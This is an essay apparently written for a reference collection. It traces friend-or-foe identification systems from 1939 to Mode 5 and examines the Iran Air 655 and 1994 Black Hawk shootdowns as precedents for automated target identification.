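# Combat identification, friend-or-foe systems and friendly fire as precedents for machine identification of targets

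## Combat identification and how friend-or-foe systems work, 1939 to the 1980s

Combat identification means deciding whether a detected object is friendly, hostile or neutral, with enough confidence to act on the answer. Crews do this before they fire, and sometimes get it wrong. Friendly fire, which military writers also call fratricide, is an attack on one's own or allied forces in the belief that they are hostile. Since 1939 armed forces have used machines for part of identification. The earliest were identification friend or foe (IFF) systems, which send a radio challenge to an object and treat a valid coded reply as proof that it is friendly.

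Friendly fire is much older than identification systems. *Who Goes There* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, describes a 1758 case in which two British detachments, one of them under George Washington, met in fog at dusk in Pennsylvania, mistook each other for the French and killed between 13 and 40 men. Wherever good records existed, the Office found that friendly fire caused more than the 2 percent of casualties military writers commonly cite, and it thought 15 to 20 percent might be normal. Misidentification explains only part of that. The US Army sorted 58 incidents of direct fire from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam by cause, and attributed 45 percent to poor coordination and 26 percent to misidentified targets. Still, a correct identification at the last moment can stop a mistake that began with a wrong turn or a lost message.

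Identification starts with a detection, which may be no more than a blip on a screen. In air defence, a computer or an operator combines successive detections into a track, a running record of one object's position and movement. If several radars cover the same sky, somebody also has to decide which of their tracks belong to the same object, a step called track correlation. Classification then assigns the track to a type, such as aircraft or ballistic missile, but does not by itself establish which side the object belongs to. *Avoiding Fratricide*, a chapter by the Office of Technology Assessment, notes that in the 1991 Gulf War Iraq flew some of the same French-built aircraft as France, and Syria, on the American side, had the same Soviet tanks as Iraq.

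A crew can mistake a friend or a neutral for an enemy and fire, or mistake an enemy for a friend and hold fire. Precautions against one error usually make the other more likely. If commanders demand near-certainty before anyone fires, friendly fire falls, but more enemies survive to attack, and past some point total losses rise.

Forces tell friend from foe in three ways, and most real decisions combine them. Cooperative identification relies on the object answering or reporting its own position, as an aircraft does when it replies to a radio challenge. Non-cooperative identification uses what a sensor can observe without the object's help, whether the sensor is an eye or a radar that measures the spin of an engine's blades. Procedural identification depends on whether the object keeps to agreed routes, heights, times or zones.

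### Radar and the Battle of Barking Creek

Before radar, the person who detected an aircraft could usually see it. Air forces painted insignia on wings in the First World War partly because pilots and gunners were shooting at their own side, and the German army gave its spotters illustrated guides. In 1928 the British considered fitting aircraft with sirens, whistles or "singing" wires that people on the ground could hear through cloud. Radar made such devices useless for identification because it could detect an aircraft at long range, at night or in cloud, but showed it only as a featureless blip.

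At 6:15 a.m. on 6 September 1939, three days after Britain entered the war, a coastal radar station reported unidentified aircraft approaching Essex from the east. The early coastal radars could pick up echoes from behind as well as in front, and the station's device for suppressing the rear echoes had failed, so British aircraft flying inland appeared as a raid from the sea. Fighter Command ordered up six Hurricane fighters from North Weald, but the sector controller sent fourteen. Two more pilots followed at a distance in reserve aircraft without the others knowing. More squadrons took off after them, including the Spitfires of 74 Squadron.

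None of these pilots had been in combat, and few had ever seen a German aircraft. They had poor radio contact with the ground and no procedure for telling British aircraft from German ones, and many of their aircraft had no IFF set. Two Spitfire pilots mistook two Hurricanes for the raiders and shot them down, killing Pilot Officer Montague Hulton-Harrop, the first British fighter pilot to die in the war. A court martial cleared both Spitfire pilots and called the shooting an unfortunate accident. Pilots later named it the Battle of Barking Creek.

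The radar gave only a direction, and everyone down the line assumed the aircraft were hostile. When the Spitfire pilots saw the Hurricanes, they were close enough to identify them by eye, but they had taken off expecting Germans. A set in the original British aircraft that answered the radar might have shown the controllers that there was no raid, though the sets of 1939 were not reliable enough to be counted on for this.

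### From resonating wires to Mark X

The first attempts at a friend-or-foe device reflected radar signals rather than transmitting their own. A metal rod half as long as a radio wave resonates with it and reflects a strong echo. In 1937 British engineers ran a wire along the fuselage of a few test aircraft and put a switch in the middle, which a rotating cam opened and closed. This made the echo strengthen and weaken in a regular rhythm that a radar operator could recognise. It worked well for one aircraft, but in a formation the unsynchronised switches would have produced a jumble, and the British never adopted it. In 1939 the US Navy tried something similar, with rods turning on a pole on top of a destroyer, which had the further weakness that any enemy could copy it. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* describes both trials.

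The next step was a set that transmits its own signal when a radar pulse arrives, now called a transponder. The British Mark I, used experimentally in 1939, amplified the radar's pulse and sent it back on the same frequency, which enlarged the aircraft's blip on the radar screen. The crew had to adjust the amplification in flight, and in the field the set worked about half the time. Mark II, which could answer radars on several frequencies, spread through the Royal Air Force from late 1940. During the Battle of Britain, in the summer of 1940, controllers followed their own fighters inland mainly by "pip-squeak", a device that made the aircraft's voice radio send out a tone at intervals. Ground stations took bearings on the tone and located the aircraft where the bearings crossed.

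A transponder that answers on the radar's own frequency has to cover every frequency that radars use, and by 1941 there were too many. Engineers therefore gave identification its own channel, which they called secondary radar. The radar could then work on any frequency, while a separate transmitter beside it sent the interrogation signal. Mark III, which used the band from 157 to 187 megahertz, became the standard set of the British, American and Canadian air forces. Mark V came too late for the war but set the frequencies that civil and military transponders still use, 1.03 gigahertz for the interrogation and 1.09 gigahertz for the reply.

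Mark X, the NATO standard from the early 1950s, encoded information in the timing of pulses. The interrogator sends a pair of pulses, and the gap between them indicates the type of reply requested: 3 microseconds for Mode 1, 5 for Mode 2 and 8 for Mode 3. The reply begins and ends with "framing" pulses, 20.3 microseconds apart. Between them were at first six time slots and later twelve, each with or without a pulse. Twelve slots allow 2¹², or 4,096, possible replies, enough to identify an individual aircraft as well as its side. By 1953 civil aviation had permission to use the same format, and military Mode 3 is the same as Mode A, which air traffic controllers use to identify airliners. A Mode 3 reply is therefore very weak evidence of allegiance, since any aircraft with an ordinary transponder can send one.

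### Challenge and reply

All these sets could help the enemy track the aircraft carrying them, because a transponder sends out a fresh signal that carries much further than a faint, reflected radar echo. *Protocols*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, reports that in January 1944 the Allies learned from decrypted German messages that the Germans were plotting British and American bombers at twice normal radar range by sending questions to their IFF sets and listening for the answers. Some experts wanted to abandon IFF altogether, it adds, since a single bomber pilot who forgot to switch off his set could give away a formation of hundreds.

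The solution was to authenticate the question as well as the answer. The US military began work on an encrypted question in 1954, which led to Mark XII, whose encrypted part is Mode 4.

1. The radar detects an aircraft. The interrogator's antenna, which sits with the radar's, points the same way.
2. The interrogator sends four pulses that set the timing, followed by up to 32 pulses that carry an encrypted message. This is the challenge.
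3. The aircraft's transponder holds the same secret key. It checks whether the pulses form a valid challenge, and if they do not, it sends nothing.
4. If they do, it transmits three pulses in all directions, after one of sixteen possible delays.
5. The interrogator matches the direction and timing of the reply with the radar echo, and the operator's screen marks that track as a friend.

Encryption here guards against exploitation, in which an enemy triggers transponders to make them reveal themselves, and spoofing, in which an enemy passes as a friend. The enemy needs a valid challenge for the first and a valid reply for the second. A reply consists of three pulses sent after one of sixteen delays. If the key determines which delay is right, a forger who guesses has a one in sixteen chance of answering a challenge correctly. An interrogator typically sends about 250 challenges a second, so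 five challenges take a fiftieth of a second, and the chance of guessing all five correctly is one in 16⁵, or roughly one in a million.

The key was the weak point in daily use. An enemy who records a genuine challenge can retransmit it and trigger every friendly transponder in range until the key changes. Changing the key in Mark XII meant distributing printed key material and entering it into the equipment by hand. Some Army air defence units in Europe complained that handling the keys was so burdensome that it stifled their training. The material carried only the lowest grade of secrecy, however, and the Office of Technology Assessment suspected that poor motivation was part of the problem. A unit that finds the keys a nuisance is more likely to have the wrong one loaded.

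Encryption does not stop a relay attack, because the attacker can pass the challenge to somebody who has the key and will answer. Anderson's version, known among security engineers as "MIG-in-the-middle", has become folklore. It comes from a South African air force officer and concerns the war in Angola in the late 1980s. South African bombers were attacking a target in Angola when Cuban MiG fighters flew south into South African air defences, which challenged them. The MiGs passed the challenge to a ground station in Angola, which transmitted it to the South African bombers overhead. The bombers' transponders answered correctly, the station sent the answer back to the MiGs, and the MiGs repeated it to the defences, which let them through.

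The episode may never have happened. After Anderson published the story, a former officer of South Africa's communications security agency objected that the country's IFF did not use encryption at the time, and that crews always switched it off over enemy territory. Others told him that similar tricks had been significant in Korea, Vietnam and the Middle East. The method does work, and thieves now use it to open cars with keyless entry by relaying the signal from a key inside the owner's house.

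The interrogator can detect a relay by the delay it adds to the reply. A correct reply that arrives within 20 milliseconds proves only that somebody with the key is within about 2,000 miles. But the interrogator also knows the aircraft's range from the radar, and radio travels 300 metres in a microsecond. Suppose the bomber that really answers is 50 kilometres beyond the MiG. The signal travels an extra 100 kilometres, so the reply arrives about 330 microseconds late and appears to come from an aircraft 50 kilometres behind the one on the screen. Mark XII relies on this check and on the interrogator's narrow beam. A relay over a short distance is harder to catch.

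### From Mark XII to Mode 5

By the 1980s the American services considered Mark XII obsolete and easy to jam. Its intended successor, Mark XV, would have changed codes automatically and in step across thousands of sets, perhaps every second, so a challenge recorded by the enemy would have become useless almost immediately. It would also have spread each pulse over a wide band of frequencies, making it harder to intercept and jam. The Pentagon cancelled it in December 1990. The forecast called for at least 17,000 sets, and the price had risen so far that some vehicles and aircraft would have gone without. This would have undermined the system, because an interrogator cannot distinguish a friend without a set from an enemy.

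Mark XII stayed in service, with some 25,000 sets in use in the early 1990s. In November 2001 the Pentagon's requirements council told the services to strengthen their Mode 4 procedures. The Air, Land, Sea Application Center responded with *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002), a manual for all four services. It appeared three months before the invasion of Iraq, where missing Mode 4 replies contributed to American missile crews firing on allied aircraft.

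Mode 5, the newer encrypted mode, does much of what Mark XV was supposed to do. It spreads its signal over a wide band and ties its codes to the time of day. It makes a reply harder to forge and a challenge harder to replay, but a missing reply still doesn't prove that an aircraft is hostile. NATO's *Allied Joint Publication (AJP)-3.3.5*, the alliance's doctrine for controlling airspace, has adopted Mode 5 as the "theatre entry standard", the equipment that forces joining an operation should bring.

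### What a reply shows and what silence leaves open

IFF identifies friends but cannot identify enemies, because an enemy has no key and no reason to answer. Denker (2017), in *Mark XIIa Mode 5 IFF*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, notes the common complaint that this makes the name a misnomer, and adds that the limitation holds only while the system works properly. When one side learns to trigger the other's transponders, a reply does identify an enemy.

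| Result of the challenge | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Valid encrypted reply | A set with the current key answered. If direction and timing match the radar echo, the aircraft is a friend | Whether the reply came through a relay or from a captured set |
| Ordinary Mode 3 reply | A transponder with that code is on board | Allegiance, since any aircraft can send it |
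| Garbled reply | Something transmitted | Two friends answering at once, interference, or an enemy's guess |
| No reply | Nothing about allegiance | An enemy, a neutral, a friend whose set is broken, switched off or absent, a wrong key at either end, jamming, or a missed signal |

The possibilities in the last row are not equally likely, and their odds depend on circumstances the interrogator cannot measure. A transponder ignores a challenge it does not recognise, so a wrong key in one aircraft stops only that aircraft from replying, while a wrong key in the interrogator stops every friendly aircraft from replying. The operator then sees a screen full of aircraft that do not reply.

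Friendly pilots also sometimes switch off their transponders on purpose. Several experienced pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that over Vietnam they had turned off their Mark XII sets as soon as they entered enemy airspace, for fear that a challenge, even a friendly one, would make the transponder give away their position. Others had done the same more recently around the Mediterranean. So the aircraft returning from a raid, whose pilots most need to be recognized, may well be the ones whose sets are off. In theory, encryption should have removed the reason for doing this, but pilots were still afraid. Their fear is rational, because the set protects them from their own side but may expose them to the enemy, which is the more immediate danger over enemy territory.

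Rules of engagement, the orders that say when and against what a crew may fire, determine how crews treat an aircraft that does not answer an IFF challenge. US Navy practice in wartime has been to treat an aircraft approaching a carrier as hostile unless it shows that it is friendly, or at least harmless, because one attacker that gets through can cripple a ship with all its aircraft and crew. Over a broad front with several layers of defence, an intruder that one layer spares will meet the next, so crews there treat an unknown aircraft as possibly friendly until they have positive evidence that it is an enemy. Under the Navy's rule, a friendly aircraft that fails to reply can be shot down. IFF adds little under the second rule, because the pilot already assumes the target might be friendly and needs evidence that it is not.

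Written rules only partly determine when a gunner fires. The more danger he feels, the less evidence of hostility he requires. In exercises, air defence crews that had just been attacked by "hostile" aircraft were much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile, whatever it was. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that crews of the shortest-range guns made the most identification errors, because a jet within their range is already very close.

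### Identifying an enemy without its help

Non-cooperative methods are meant to fill the last row of the table. The simplest is to listen for an aircraft's radar and radio transmissions, which have characteristic frequencies and pulses. Another is to bounce radar waves off the turning blades inside a jet's air intake, which shift the waves' frequency slightly in a pattern peculiar to that type of engine. The pattern identifies only the engine, however, and the Boeing 757 airliner shares its engine with the C-17 military transport. Engines can also vary within one type of aircraft, as they do among American F-16 fighters, whose engines come from different makers.

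High-resolution radar identifies an aircraft by its shape. An ordinary radar pulse lasts about a microsecond and is some 300 metres long, far too long to show any detail of a fighter. A pulse of 3 nanoseconds is under a metre long and can distinguish separate parts of the airframe. The radar compares the pattern with a stored catalogue, which needs entries for every relevant aircraft from every angle and with every load of weapons. Governments hesitate to share these catalogues with allies, partly because an enemy who knew which features the computer used could disguise them.

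On test ranges in the early 1990s, a few percent of the targets that these methods identified as hostile were friendly. How serious this is depends on the base rate, the share of observed objects that are hostile. Suppose a device wrongly marks 3 percent of friends as hostile and correctly marks 95 percent of enemies. If half of 1,000 aircraft are enemies, it flags 475 enemies and 15 friends. If only 20 are enemies, the same device flags 19 enemies and about 29 friends, so most of the aircraft it marks as hostile are friendly. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that in wars where the United States dominates the air, the same small error rate could make friendly fire cause as many losses as the enemy does.

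Combining methods reduces the number of friends misidentified. If a non-cooperative sensor marks 10 percent of friends as hostile, and IFF then fails to recognise 10 percent of those, both methods fail for only 1 percent of friends. This assumes that the two failures are independent, and the Office noted that in war they may not be. Battle damage can change an aircraft's radar signature and disable its transponder at the same time.

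### Zones, corridors and the defenders' own aircraft

The older alternative is to keep friendly aircraft out of the line of fire. Air forces and armies have long divided the sky into zones where missiles may fire at anything and zones reserved for fighters, with corridors through the missile belt for aircraft going out and coming back. The enemy can watch where those aircraft fly, so the corridors have to move often, and everyone involved has to know their current positions.

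When identification fails, the losses can be large. On the night of 11 July 1943, off Sicily, American ships and shore batteries fired on 144 transport aircraft carrying American paratroopers and shot down 23. The aircraft were following a route that commanders had arranged beforehand, but German bombers had been attacking the anchorage that evening, and once one gun opened fire, others followed.

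Missiles widened the problem. In the October 1973 war, Egypt's missile batteries in the Sinai kept the Israeli Air Force from doing its work with its usual tactics, according to the U.S. Air Force doctrine manual *Counterair Operations* (2019). The Egyptian air force could not interfere with the Israeli army, and for 48 hours movement on both sides nearly stopped. Egyptian batteries also shot down some of their own side's aircraft, but published counts differ too much to give a reliable number.

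Patriot, the US Army's long-range air defence missile, made it even harder to divide airspace between fighters and missiles. Its range would have left little airspace in Europe for fighters alone. Its batteries could not positively identify an enemy aircraft and had to wait for higher headquarters to identify it, over data links that a large battle could overload. In the 1991 Gulf War, commanders dealt with this by forbidding Patriot crews to fire at aircraft. No ground battery shot down a friendly aircraft, although friendly aircraft strayed into the Army's air defence areas many times, but Patriot also contributed almost nothing to defence against aircraft.

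## Iran Air 655 and the Black Hawks: identification errors by trained crews, 1988 to 1994

Crews who are free to fire at aircraft, unlike the Patriot crews of 1991, have to identify them first. Twice in six years, well-trained American crews with modern sensors got it wrong. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. On 14 April 1994 the pilots of two American F-15 fighters mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. Only the second case was friendly fire, because the airliner was neutral. In both cases, American equipment had picked up signs of the aircraft's true identity before anyone fired.

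### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system linking long-range radar, computers and missiles that could track many targets at once. The ship had entered the Persian Gulf in late May 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, to join an American force protecting merchant shipping. A year earlier an Iraqi aircraft had attacked the frigate USS *Stark* by mistake, and since then the rules of engagement had stressed that captains did not have to be shot at before they could fire. Intelligence reports warned of an Iranian attack over the 4 July weekend, and Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield also used by airliners.

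On the morning of 3 July the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats, one of which had fired near its helicopter. Cox (2018), the director of the US Navy's history office, adds in *The Fog of War* that the ship had crossed into Iranian waters against standing orders, and that censors at first removed this from the official report. One of the ship's two guns jammed. To aim the other, the ship turned so hard that books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information centre, the darkened room where the crew watch their displays. The captain, William Rogers, was following the boats on his screen and relied on an officer beside him to tell him about aircraft.

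Iran Air Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 0647 Greenwich time, 27 minutes late. Missiles hit it seven minutes later. The Aegis computers had recorded radar measurements and many of the operators' button presses, so investigators could compare the recordings with the crew's testimony. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation, reported in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

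| Time | What the Aegis computers recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 0647 | An aircraft 47 miles away, sending an ordinary Mode 3 reply, code 6760 | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 0650 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, climbing, Mode 3 only | The identification supervisor announces a military Mode 2 reply and a possible F-14. An operator puts "F-14" beside the track on the large screen |
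| 0651 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet, climbing | The ship tells the task force commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turns away. An officer calls out that it may be an airliner, and Rogers raises a hand to show he has heard |
| 0652 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet, climbing | Rogers holds fire. Some operators later recall that a descent began about now |
| 0653 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, 371 knots | Reports of falling altitude begin on the voice circuit |
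| 0654 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, 385 knots as the first missile leaves | Operators recall a height of 6,000 to 8,000 feet. One recalls a speed of 445 knots |

The missiles struck the airliner at 13,500 feet, eight miles from the ship. It had climbed throughout its flight and stayed inside its assigned airway. For the first weeks, however, the public heard the crew's version. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had said the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside the normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared these statements with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted them on speed, height and route.

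### The military reply, the descent and the change of track number

Only military aircraft use Mode 2, and American intelligence associated code 1100 with Iranian F-14s. The airliner could not have sent it, because Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with a Mode 2 set. The supervisor saw the code on a separate IFF console, which displayed replies from a chosen distance that the operator had to reset by hand as the target moved. The supervisor had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. During that time its symbol moved towards the ship, but the console still displayed replies from the airfield. Layers of air just above the sea were also carrying radio signals unusually far that morning. Fogarty concluded that the reply could have come from a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas. The main Aegis computers, which attach each reply to a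 track, never held a Mode 2 reply for the airliner.

Other checks that might have corrected the label either misled the crew or gave them no useful information. A sailor looked for the flight in the airline schedule and didn't find it. Cox attributes this partly to the dark room, a time-zone difference and the late take-off. The large screen showed the airway, a corridor 20 miles wide, as a single line. Rogers believed that airliners kept to the centre, so an aircraft three or four miles to one side looked suspicious. The radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one.

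The false descent is harder to explain. The radar and the airliner's own transponder both showed it climbing steadily, and the heights reported to Rogers were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then a petty officer who had been calling out updates in every gap on the voice circuit began to report that the aircraft was descending. Fogarty suggested that he might have swapped range and altitude on his small display, or might have called out only the range, which was falling, so that listeners took it for height. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist proposed "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who is sure of a story unconsciously bends new data to fit it. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought this the most reasonable explanation. The source of one false memory is clearer. Several men remembered a height of 7,800 feet, and the tapes show the aircraft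 passing that height 33 seconds after the missile hit it, as it fell to the sea.

The Navy's own accounts disagree about the change of track number. Ships share their tracks over a data link, and each track has a number. The *Vincennes* first reported the airliner as track 4474. The computers then matched it with a track from the frigate USS *Sides* and kept that ship's number, 4131, while 4474 passed to another aircraft. In Cox's account, Rogers asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. This was true of the aircraft that then had the number, an American Navy jet over the Gulf of Oman that was returning to its carrier.

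The U.S. Department of Defense inquiry ruled out a mix-up over the data link because no two aircraft had carried the number 4131 at once. This does not answer Cox's point, which concerns the airliner's old number, 4474. The inquiry's own timeline shows an operator opening track 4474 at 0652 and finding an aircraft 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. The ship afterwards reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, although it was flying at about 385. Confusing range with altitude would not explain that error, but asking about the wrong track would. The match is only suggestive, because investigators could not recover what Rogers selected on his own console.

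David Carlson, captain of USS *Sides*, correctly judged that the aircraft was no threat, although his ship was 18 miles away and had older equipment. He had a missile radar pointed at the aircraft, which would normally make a military pilot react, but it kept climbing and gave off no fighter radar signals. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, Carlson thought the track had not behaved like a combat aircraft. He did not pass this on. Cox explains that he assumed the Aegis ship had a better picture than his own, so the reputation of the more advanced system helped to keep a correct identification off the radio.

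The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about whether the errors changed the outcome. Crowe argued that without the F-14 label the track would have stayed "unidentified, assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. He also doubted that the report of a descent, which came 20 to 30 seconds before the decision, was decisive. Crist thought this report might have been pivotal. He censured the officer beside Rogers, who did not look at the correct altitude on the console in front of him and testified of his operators, "I had no reason to doubt them". Crowe recommended withdrawing the censure, and the Secretary of Defense agreed.

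Crist's argument is stronger. Rogers had said he would fire when the aircraft came within 20 miles, but he held off because it showed no sign of a fighter's radar. He was therefore still weighing evidence, and a report that the aircraft was climbing would have been further evidence.

### Two helicopters over northern Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States, Britain, France and Turkey barred Iraqi aircraft from the part of Iraq north of the 36th parallel to protect the Kurds. American Army Black Hawks carried officers and supplies around this zone. An AWACS, a large radar aircraft with a crew of air controllers, monitored the zone from Turkish airspace. Each day, fighters first searched the zone for hostile aircraft, and under the operation's rules no other aircraft was supposed to enter until they had finished. The helicopters often operated outside this scheme. On 14 April 1994,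 the daily flying order listed their flights "as required", without times.

Two Black Hawks left Zakhu, a town in the zone, with American, British, French and Turkish officers and Kurdish representatives aboard. The AWACS crew knew the helicopters were flying east, but the pilots of the two F-15s that arrived to search the zone did not. When the fighters' radar found two slow contacts, the pilots challenged them by IFF.

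| Mode | What the helicopters were using | What the F-15 pilots got |
|---|---|---|
| 1, a general signal with 32 possible codes | The code for flights outside the zone | No reply. Their sets held the code for inside the zone |
| 2, a code for each aircraft | The correct code for the day | No reply, though some of their challenges should have shown one |
| 4, encrypted | A set whose state nobody could establish afterwards | The lead pilot: a friendly reply for about a second, then nothing on two more attempts. The second pilot: nothing on one attempt |

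Other Black Hawk pilots said they routinely kept the outside code in the zone and that nobody had told them it was wrong. Major General James Andrus, who headed the Air Force's accident board, blamed that code for the missing Mode 1 reply. In *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, disagreed and endorsed a later Air Force analysis of the settings the lead pilot described. With those settings, his set should have displayed any Mode 1 or Mode 2 reply on two of his attempts, whatever its code. The AWACS was receiving the helicopters' Mode 1 and Mode 2 replies at the time, so they were transmitting.

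Nobody has explained the missing Mode 4 replies. Andrus's opinion, reproduced in full in the printed edition of GAO's *Review of USAF Investigation of Fratricide Incident*, lists five possible causes: both F-15 pilots selected the wrong mode, their equipment mishandled the replies, the two helicopters garbled each other's replies because they were flying close together with the same code, mountains blocked the signal, or the helicopters had the wrong codes. The US Army's commander in Europe objected that no evidence supported the wrong-code explanation. Later tests found that the lead pilot's equipment worked, but that the second pilot's could not display Mode 4 replies from the test set.

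The single reply that the lead pilot received deserved more weight than it got. He reported it on the day as a positive Mode 4 response, but nine days later described it to the board as a momentary "anomaly". An Iraqi helicopter lacked the key needed to answer, so even one valid reply followed by silence should have left a strong suspicion that the contacts were friendly, unless the equipment was faulty or another friendly aircraft had answered.

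The rules next required the pilots to identify the helicopters by sight. Each made one pass. The lead pilot told GAO that he looked for three to four seconds, and that he had stayed high as long as he could because he feared ground fire, enemy aircraft and hitting the ground. The second pilot looked from farther away, for two to three seconds. The Black Hawks carried fuel tanks on stub wings, while the Hind, a Soviet-built helicopter that Iraq flew, carries weapons on its stub wings. Neither pilot had received recent, adequate training in telling such aircraft apart. The board later filmed an F-15 making passes at a Black Hawk, and Andrus concluded that the pilots were unlikely to have seen the markings at the speeds and distances of the real passes.

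The lead pilot identified two Hinds and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman, the more senior officer and an instructor, had seen two helicopters but could not identify them, and he did not tell the lead pilot this. Each pilot then fired one missile and destroyed one helicopter.

Nobody on the AWACS intervened. The fighters reported unknown contacts twice, and the controllers did not mention the Black Hawks. Replies from the helicopters began to appear on the AWACS displays about seven minutes before the shooting, at first intermittently, then continuously for two minutes. In the last two minutes the symbols for the fighters and the helicopters were too close together to distinguish. Andrus found no evidence that the controllers had noticed or understood any of this. Their commander had flown once in three months and did not meet the current qualification standard. Neither the controllers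 nor the officer on board who represented the operation's commanders regarded helicopter flights as part of the air operation. The helicopter crews could not identify themselves by voice because they were on a different radio frequency.

That officer, the Airborne Command Element, had the authority to stop the fighters. The operation's orders required pilots to report any interception of an unidentified aircraft to him, but the F-15 pilots did not. He heard them discuss a visual identification and began to consider whether the contacts were bait in an Iraqi trap. He testified that he had no idea the pilots would act so quickly.

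### Expectation, display design and drift

Expectation can account for much of what both crews saw. After the label "F-14" appeared on a screen aboard the *Vincennes*, crew members took height reports to mean that the aircraft was diving, and the ship addressed some of its radio warnings to an "Iranian fighter" or an "Iranian F-14". Warnings on the military distress frequency were of little use to an airliner, and even on the civil frequency the ship addressed an "unidentified" or "unknown" aircraft. The crew then treated the pilot's silence as evidence that he was hostile, although their own belief had shaped the warnings he did not answer.

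In northern Iraq, the rule that fighters entered the zone first had a similar effect, because it implied that any aircraft already there was an intruder. The lead pilot told GAO that he had seen no Iraqi flag and no hostile behaviour, and had assumed the helicopters were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq.

These expectations had some basis in experience. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and 2 to airliners. Most airliners flew high on easily recognised routes, so crews seldom needed to challenge them, and the aircraft they did challenge were nearly always military. This experience did not cover an airliner on a short flight, still low as it climbed out of a shared airfield.

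Stress is a plausible explanation for only one of the two errors. On the *Vincennes* the crew were in a gunfight, and Rogers had less than four minutes between first hearing of the threat and deciding to fire. The operation's mission director told GAO that the F-15 pilots had time to fly back to Turkish airspace, refuel and return before the helicopters reached the 36th parallel. GAO's interviews suggest that they hurried because of rivalry with the F-16 squadron. F-16s had scored the operation's only previous victory over a hostile aircraft, and two more were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later. That explanation comes from commanders who had their own reasons to blame the pilots, though the second pilot conceded that they should have made another pass.

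The large screens that Rogers and his officers watched on the *Vincennes* showed a track's course and speed but not its current altitude. Altitude appeared only as a number on the small console displays, so someone had to remember one reading and compare it with the next to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and find a way to make the IFF console follow the selected track. Crowe suggested adding the word "ascending" or "descending". The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Secretary of Defense Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for operators. A better screen might well have exposed the false descent. It would have done less to prevent the F-14 label, because the supervisor had correctly read a console that was set to the wrong place.

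Scott Snook, an American Army officer who studied organisations, gave the best-known account of the Black Hawk case in *Friendly Fire* (2000). He looked beyond the errors of that morning and found what he called "practical drift" over the previous three years. Planners write rules to keep every unit coordinated in an emergency. On ordinary days the units hardly depend on one another, so each can safely settle into habits that suit its own work, while assuming that the others still follow the original rules. These mistaken assumptions become dangerous only when the units suddenly need one another.

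The official findings closely fit Snook's account. Helicopters flew in the zone before the fighters had searched it and kept the wrong Mode 1 code, and controllers paid them little attention. The operation had logged more than 50,000 flying hours without a major accident, so nobody had much reason to change. Snook's account also explains why so many safeguards were missing at once, which expectation alone cannot.

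Drift explains the pilots' conduct less well. The board's legal adviser told GAO that reporting interceptions to the Airborne Command Element "may not have been common practice", which suggests drift. But about a week before the shootdown, F-15 pilots had at first ignored that officer's orders to break off an interception, and the operation's director had then told the squadron's representative at a meeting that the officer's word was final. GAO could not establish whether the second pilot was there, though officials said that the whole fighter community knew of the meeting. If so, the pilots failed to follow a rule they had just been reminded of. Drift also happened over years, while the misidentification took seconds. Drift explains how the helicopters' safety came to depend on one pilot's glance, but he misidentified them because of what he expected to see.

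The Air Force's own task force reached a narrower conclusion, attributing the shootdown to two performance failures, one by the AWACS crew and one by the F-15 pilots, and finding no wider problem in the service. The corrections were closer to Snook's view. Within days, commanders had begun putting helicopter flight times in the daily order, installing radios that let helicopters talk to fighters, requiring a Mode 4 check before any aircraft entered the zone, and painting white stripes on the Black Hawks' rotor blades. The military investigated 14 officers and court-martialed one, the senior director of the AWACS crew, who was acquitted.

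### "The machine was right"

The *Vincennes* case seems to make a strong argument for more automation. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported, from leaked findings, that investigators had blamed the operators of Aegis rather than its equipment. Fogarty thought the system had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its computers. The computers had the airliner's correct altitude, speed, course and transponder reply throughout. The errors arose as the crew read the data and passed it to the captain, and a system that fed its data straight into the decision would have bypassed the men who made them.

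The computers measured the aircraft's position and recorded the code it sent, but they did not identify it. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to tell what type of aircraft it was tracking. An operator applied the label "unknown, assumed enemy" under a standing procedure, and a computer following the same procedure would have applied it too.

Accurate data would not have removed the problems that Crowe said Rogers could not discount. The airliner had left an airfield that the Iranian air force used, was approaching the ship, emitted no signals that settled its identity, and did not answer warnings. Its climb, its position in an airway and its Mode 3 reply suggested a civilian flight, but Iranian military aircraft had also flown along airways and had used every IFF mode except the encrypted one. An automatic system would have spared Flight 655 only if its designers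 had decided beforehand that a steady climb outweighed the other evidence, and they would have had the same intelligence reports about Bandar Abbas when they made that judgement.

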